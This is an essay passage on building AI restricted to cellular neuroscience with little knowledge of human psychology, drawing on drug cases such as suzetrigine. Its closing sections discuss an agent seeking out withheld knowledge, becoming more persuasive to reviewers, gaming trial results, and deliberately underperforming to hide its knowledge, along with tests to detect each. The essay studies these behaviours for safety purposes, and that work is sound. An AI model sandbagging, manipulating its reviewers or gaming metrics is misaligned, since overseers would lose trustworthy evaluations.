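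Training on permitted data can also restore some of what a filter removes. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The same training improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead by 0.091.

However, removing some viral families from the training data of a model with 650 million parameters had little effect on how well it predicted the others, so the model mostly had to train on a family's sequences to predict them well. Ion channels have much less in common with human choices than viral proteins have with each other. Training a model of this kind on ion channel sequences is therefore very unlikely to teach it what people want, although the experiment does not rule this out for far more capable systems.

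Training on the sequences that the filter had removed restored the largest model's performance for less than 80 dollars of computing time. Researchers have also trained Evo 2 on the viral genomes that its developers left out, which improved some of its abilities. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the loss they had recovered.

But adding psychology to a protein model would be much harder than restoring viral proteins, which are made of the same amino acids as the other proteins it was trained on. The model cannot process an article about people, so nobody can supply knowledge of psychology in a prompt. A developer would have to add a new vocabulary and train the model on language almost from scratch.

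This protection also depends on what the researchers measured. A table of people's choices contains no prose but still records human decisions, and a file of cell recordings can list each donor's IQ. A developer would have to check every column of such a file, but that is easier than checking every sentence of an article.

A model trained only on measurements is also less useful. It could predict how a mutation changes a channel, but it could not take BrainBench, because it could not read a description of an experiment. Scientists would have to turn each problem into sequences or voltages for the model and explain the results themselves.

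## An AI restricted to cellular neuroscience

A developer trying the proposal on cells and synapses would first have to choose what kind of system to build. Existing methods allow at least three designs, which differ greatly in how much information about people they contain before they are put to use.

### Three designs

A measurement predictor learns only from physical data, such as protein structures, currents through channels and images of cells. AlphaFold2 and RFdiffusion are close to this design. Such a system starts with almost no information about people, though *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. A database with far more recordings of the heart channel hERG than of a snail's channels reflects human worries about heart trouble. But a network without language could hardly use that imbalance to predict what anyone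 will do. It would learn more about people only if someone added data about them, for example by leaving donors' IQ scores in a file.

A cellular language model learns from articles about channels, synapses and single neurons, after a filter has removed the passages about behaviour. Unlike the predictor, it can read about an experiment and propose the next one. It would learn that people have diseases they want to cure. It would also learn something about persuasion, because scientists write introductions to convince editors and reviewers that a result matters. Users could teach it psychology much more simply by pasting an article on the subject into a prompt.

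A general agent is a leading commercial model with instructions to stay within cellular topics. The instructions limit what it works on but don't remove its knowledge. Even Llama, without extra training, predicted people's choices almost as well as psychologists' models. The general agent therefore isn't a restricted AI. It can also learn about particular people while it works, from web searches, shared files and its users' messages.

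### Suzetrigine, from channel to patient

Pain starts with electrical signals in nerve cells, but doctors usually have to ask patients how much it hurts. The new painkiller suzetrigine therefore shows where a project on ion channels begins to need psychology. The drug, which Vertex Pharmaceuticals sells as Journavx, blocks Nav1.8, a sodium channel found mainly in nerve cells outside the brain and spinal cord that detect injury. The American drug regulator, the FDA, approved it in January 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain.

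The choice of target relied partly on what people feel. *Why does therapeutic drug development take so long?* (Berg, 2026) traces the drug back to research on squid nerves and to animal toxins that helped scientists identify sodium channels. Humans have nine closely related sodium channels, and two of them, Nav1.7 and Nav1.8, appeared to be involved in pain. The case grew stronger when some people from families in Pakistan, who felt no physical pain, were found to have mutations in the gene for Nav1.7. Scientists could not have learned from a list of channel structures that these people felt no pain.

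Once people had chosen the target, the search for a molecule needed no psychology. Bravo, Ajala and colleagues (2026), in *From ion channel biology to clinical practice*, report that 0.68 nanomoles of suzetrigine per litre halve the Nav1.8 current in human nerve cells. The drug is more than 31,000 times as selective for Nav1.8 as for any other sodium channel. If one drug molecule blocks one channel, the share of channels blocked at a concentration c is

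share blocked = c / (c + c₅₀)

where c₅₀ is the concentration that blocks half of them. Blocking 90 percent of the Nav1.8 channels takes 9 × 0.68, or about 6.1 nanomoles per litre. The same concentration would block less than 0.03 percent of any other kind of sodium channel. A developer could give a measurement predictor exactly this goal, because it refers only to molecules and currents.

In mouse neurons, c₅₀ is about 350 nanomoles per litre, so the concentration that blocks 90 percent of the human channels would block less than 2 percent of the mouse ones. Bravo and colleagues say this is partly why the choice of human doses drew on models of the human channel and not only on rodents. *Pharmacological inhibition of NaV1.8 by suzetrigine reveals potent analgesic potential* describes several experiments that tested higher doses on mice, for example by measuring how readily an injured animal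 pulled its paw away. The results concern behaviour, but they fail the specificity test because they concern the behaviour of mice.

Vertex needed human psychology when it had to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots*, the two main trials enrolled 2,191 patients who had just had a tummy tuck or bunion surgery. The patients rated their pain from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). For each rating, researchers multiplied the fall in pain since the start by the hours since the previous rating, then added up the results over 48 hours. Dividing the total by 48 gives the average fall in points. The table also includes Bravo and colleagues' calculation of the percentage of patients who stopped treatment because it wasn't working.

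| Result | Suzetrigine | Opioid with acetaminophen | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in pain after a tummy tuck | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Average fall in pain after bunion surgery | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Stopped treatment after a tummy tuck | 10.6% | 15.5% | 28.6% |
| Stopped treatment after bunion surgery | 12.0% | 7.9% | 16.2% |

Suzetrigine beat placebo by about 1 point in one trial and 0.6 in the other. Bravo and colleagues question whether such differences matter much to patients. If relief is normally distributed, then by their figures a random patient on suzetrigine would report more relief than one on placebo about 65 percent of the time after a tummy tuck and 59 percent after bunion surgery.

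These results contain information about human decisions, since giving up on a treatment is a choice. If tummy-tuck patients were split equally between suzetrigine and a placebo, knowing which one a patient received would provide about 0.04 bits of information about whether that patient gave up. That is small, but about three times what the polygenic score provides about risk tolerance. The trial data therefore pass the prediction test weakly, and they pass the influence test for anyone who can prescribe the drug.

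The drug's effect on the channel does not determine its effect on patients. Vertex also tested suzetrigine on people with painful sciatica, which affects a nerve root in the lower back. After 12 weeks, average pain had fallen by 2.02 points on suzetrigine and 1.98 on placebo. Fierce Biotech's *Vertex's pain trial hits endpoint but sinks stock* explains that the trial still met its main goal because Vertex had not designed it to detect a difference between the two groups. A measurement predictor could not predict this result from the molecule's effect on Nav1.8, which was the same in both kinds of patient. After feedback from the FDA, people at Vertex again chose which kind of pain to treat, dropping plans for another sciatica trial and turning to nerve pain caused by diabetes, according to pharmaphorum's *Vertex is smarting from a pain portfolio setback*.

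### Repairing an epilepsy channel

Bravo and colleagues list four sodium channel genes linked to epilepsy. One of them, *SCN1A*, encodes Nav1.1, a channel found mainly in inhibitory neurons. In Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy, one of the two copies of this gene usually doesn't work. The inhibitory neurons then fire too little, and the circuits they normally restrain become overactive. If the cells have half the normal number of channels, a repair could make the healthy copy produce twice as many.

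An AI could look for such a repair, and check that treated cells fire normally, without knowing any psychology. It could also help with the first measure of success in patients, because electrodes on the scalp can detect many seizures without anyone questioning the patient. But variants of *SCN1A* are also associated with autism and intellectual disability. Parents want to know whether their child will talk, sleep and get on with other children, and doctors often use questionnaires to find out. Deciding whether fewer seizures are enough requires human psychology.

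### Modelling vesicle release and tracing neurons

A model of vesicle release fails all three tests throughout, which makes it the safest of the five projects. Suppose a synapse has five release sites, and each has a 10 percent chance of releasing a vesicle when a spike arrives. All five sites then fail to release a vesicle 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If the calcium concentration rises by 10 percent and release depends on its fourth power, each site's chance rises to 14.6 percent and the rate of complete failure falls to 45 percent. Researchers can check these predictions against currents in the receiving cell without knowing what the cell's signals mean to the animal.

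Automated tracing is almost as safe. A microscope images thousands of very thin slices of brain, and a neural network labels which pixels in each slice belong to the same neuron. Even if the network has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a branch at each slice, it will follow the branch through 10,000 slices without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. People therefore have to correct its work, and they also draw the outlines it is trained on.

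A little human psychology can enter at this step. A network trained to copy people's outlines may learn which thin branches they tend to miss. If the training data also include a log of each person's clicks and hesitations, that log is a record of human decisions much like the one from the experiment with black and white pixels. It reveals little about psychology in general, but it concerns the people who check the AI's work. Developers can leave the log out. The network's tracing matters more, because a complete and detailed map of one person's brain could be the starting point for an emulation.

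### A drug to strengthen memory

Developing a memory drug requires psychology earlier than the other projects do. An AI could search for a molecule that increases long-term potentiation in a slice of hippocampus, but stronger synapses don't necessarily improve memory. If two synapses have strengths of 3 and 1, a drug that doubles both leaves the first three times as strong as the second. To find out which change would help, researchers need to know what an animal or a person remembers.

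The receptor CCR5 normally ends the period in which a mouse can link two memories, so a drug that blocks it might prolong that period. Whether a patient would benefit depends on which memories become linked. Linking a name to a face is useful, but linking a harmless street to an assault could be very distressing. Choosing CCR5 as a drug target therefore requires a view about human memory, and testing the drug requires people to recall words, faces or events from their own lives.

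The results could also pass the influence test, because changing what people remember can change what they choose later. A developer could still use a measurement predictor to find a molecule that fits CCR5, but should leave the choice of receptor and all human testing to people.

### Can people supply the missing psychology?

An AI that knows nothing about people can't tell which problems are worth solving. *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges this and says humans, or systems that don't model humans, would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. The suzetrigine project could have worked this way. People would have chosen Nav1.8, the AI would have searched for a molecule, and doctors would have asked patients how they felt.

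This arrangement is weak because people leave things out of their requests. If a developer asks for a molecule that blocks Nav1.8 and spares the other eight sodium channels, the AI might find one that also blocks the potassium channel hERG. The developer can fix this by adding hERG to the list. But no list of channels fully captures dizziness or nausea, so people would discover some mistakes only in trials, which are slow and expensive. The AI also couldn't help explain why sciatica patients improved as much on placebo as on the drug.

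However, the AI's ignorance of human psychology is also an advantage. Suppose a general agent had the goal of increasing the difference between suzetrigine and placebo in the next trial. It could recommend patients who respond weakly to placebos, or change how nurses describe the pain scale. Either might improve the result without improving the drug. An AI that only predicts cellular measurements could improve its score by finding a molecule with a better effect on the measured ion channels, or by exploiting errors in those measurements, but it couldn't exploit patients' expectations.

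### What today's biology systems learned from

The most serious practical objection is that an AI may need general human writing to be good at science. Leading AI companies have not avoided such writing. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes work with six organisations that develop medicines, and the company's own search for drugs against rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Claude is a general-purpose language model, which is the design with the most knowledge of people.

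OpenAI has a more specialised system, GPT‑Rosalind, which Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) describes as a large language model trained on common biology workflows. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that in one test with unpublished RNA sequences, the best of ten attempts at predicting what the sequences do ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts.

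GPT‑Rosalind has specialised training but isn't a restricted AI. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) says the updated model combines the coding and tool use of GPT‑5.5, a general model, with greater skill in biology. Neither announcement lists the training data, but a developer should assume that the model contains a great deal of knowledge about people. OpenAI limits which organisations can use GPT‑Rosalind, to prevent biological misuse, but this doesn't remove any of that knowledge.

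The update also shows how much a general model can do without the extra training:

| Test | GPT‑Rosalind | GPT‑5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| Practical laboratory work | 63.2% | 55.8% |

GPT‑5.5 reached between 88 and 94 percent of GPT‑Rosalind's score on each test. This suggests that most of the specialised model's ability comes from general training, but it doesn't suggest that the training had to include novels and news reports. To test that, someone would have to train an equally large model on scientific text alone. The small GPT-2 matched neuroscientists on BrainBench, which is encouraging, but BrainBench tests predicting results, and that is much easier than planning a project.

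Systems that learn mainly from molecular data remain important. Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, reports that Isomorphic raised 5 billion dollars and Boltz 110 million. Both companies develop AI that predicts how molecules fold or fit together. An AI restricted to measurements can therefore still be a good scientific tool, although a person or another system has to do the planning. If a general agent does it, the combined system knows as much about people as that agent does.

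### Feedback and drift

Human supervision can undo the restriction because, as Shah argued, an AI also learns about its reviewers from their feedback. If reviewers only approve or reject, each verdict provides at most one bit, so 10,000 verdicts provide at most 10,000 bits. That is far less than a library of articles contains, but a model of human decisions can be small, as with prospect theory, which needed only four fitted numbers. So 10,000 bits could be enough to learn what a small group of reviewers tends to miss.

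*Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that some safety methods could use an independent algorithm in place of human feedback. If a model predicts measurements, the algorithm can compare its predicted currents with recorded ones. A language model restricted to cellular neuroscience that proposes experiments is harder to supervise this way, because measuring an experiment's outcome doesn't show whether the reasons for doing it were sound. Its developer could let people veto proposals without training the model on their decisions. The model would then learn less about the reviewers, but it also couldn't learn from their corrections.

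A capable agent may also look for the knowledge that its developers left out, even if it intends no harm. An agent working on a memory drug has an obvious reason to read about memory tests, and one whose proposals keep failing review has a reason to find out what reviewers like. GPT‑Rosalind can use an OpenAI add-on that connects it to more than 50 databases, literature sources and biology tools, including sources of clinical evidence. A search for a dopamine receptor could easily return articles on gambling.

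Developers can reduce this risk by disconnecting the agent from the internet, allowing only approved databases and recording every search. These measures make sense for a cellular language model, which starts with little knowledge of psychology. They achieve less for a general agent, because it has already learned most of what it would find by searching. A measurement predictor without tools or language cannot search.

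### Testing for a breach

The most direct evidence of whether a restricted AI has remained ignorant of people is how well it predicts their choices. For a language model, the developer could collect lottery choices that appear nowhere in its training data and measure the model's average surprisal on them, in bits, before and after each stage of training. The test should leave out each person's earlier choices, so that the model can't succeed by continuing a pattern.

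A model that gets better at English gets better at predicting almost any text, so a fall in surprise would not by itself prove a breach. The developer could train a second model on the same amount of text about geology and compare the two. Comparing the original model's predictions of human choices with its predictions of a simple computer program's choices would also help with the specificity test. If it improved only on the human choices, it would probably have learned something about people.

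Detecting a small improvement over guessing requires a large test. The developer needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a predictor that is right 55 percent of the time from random guessing, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the predictor is right 51 percent of the time, the number rises to about 19,600. Public datasets contain millions of choices, so tests of this size are feasible, although several answers from the same person are not fully independent.

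A measurement predictor can't take a description of a lottery as input, so researchers could convert the prizes and probabilities into numbers, add a small new component to the network and train it on human choices. They would do the same with an untrained network of identical design. If the predictor needed far fewer examples than the untrained network to match people's choices, its training on measurements might have captured something about human choice. This comparison is essential because untrained networks matched brain scans surprisingly well in Parra's experiments.

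Testing how well an AI predicts choices can miss one that has learned little about how people choose between lotteries but a lot about its reviewers. To check for this, the developer could mix deliberately unsound designs into the tasks, have the AI write the case for each one and count how many the reviewers approve. If the approval rate rose from 10 to 20 percent after training, while the designs were no better, the AI would have become more persuasive. Detecting a rise of that size reliably takes about 200 unsound designs before training and 200 after.

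A capable model might also hide its knowledge by answering badly on purpose. The developer can check for this by briefly training the model further on human choices. If a few hundred steps make the restricted model as accurate as an unfiltered one, it probably had the knowledge already, because a model without it should need much more training. The developer should run this check on a copy of the model and then delete the copy, because it will have learned to predict people.
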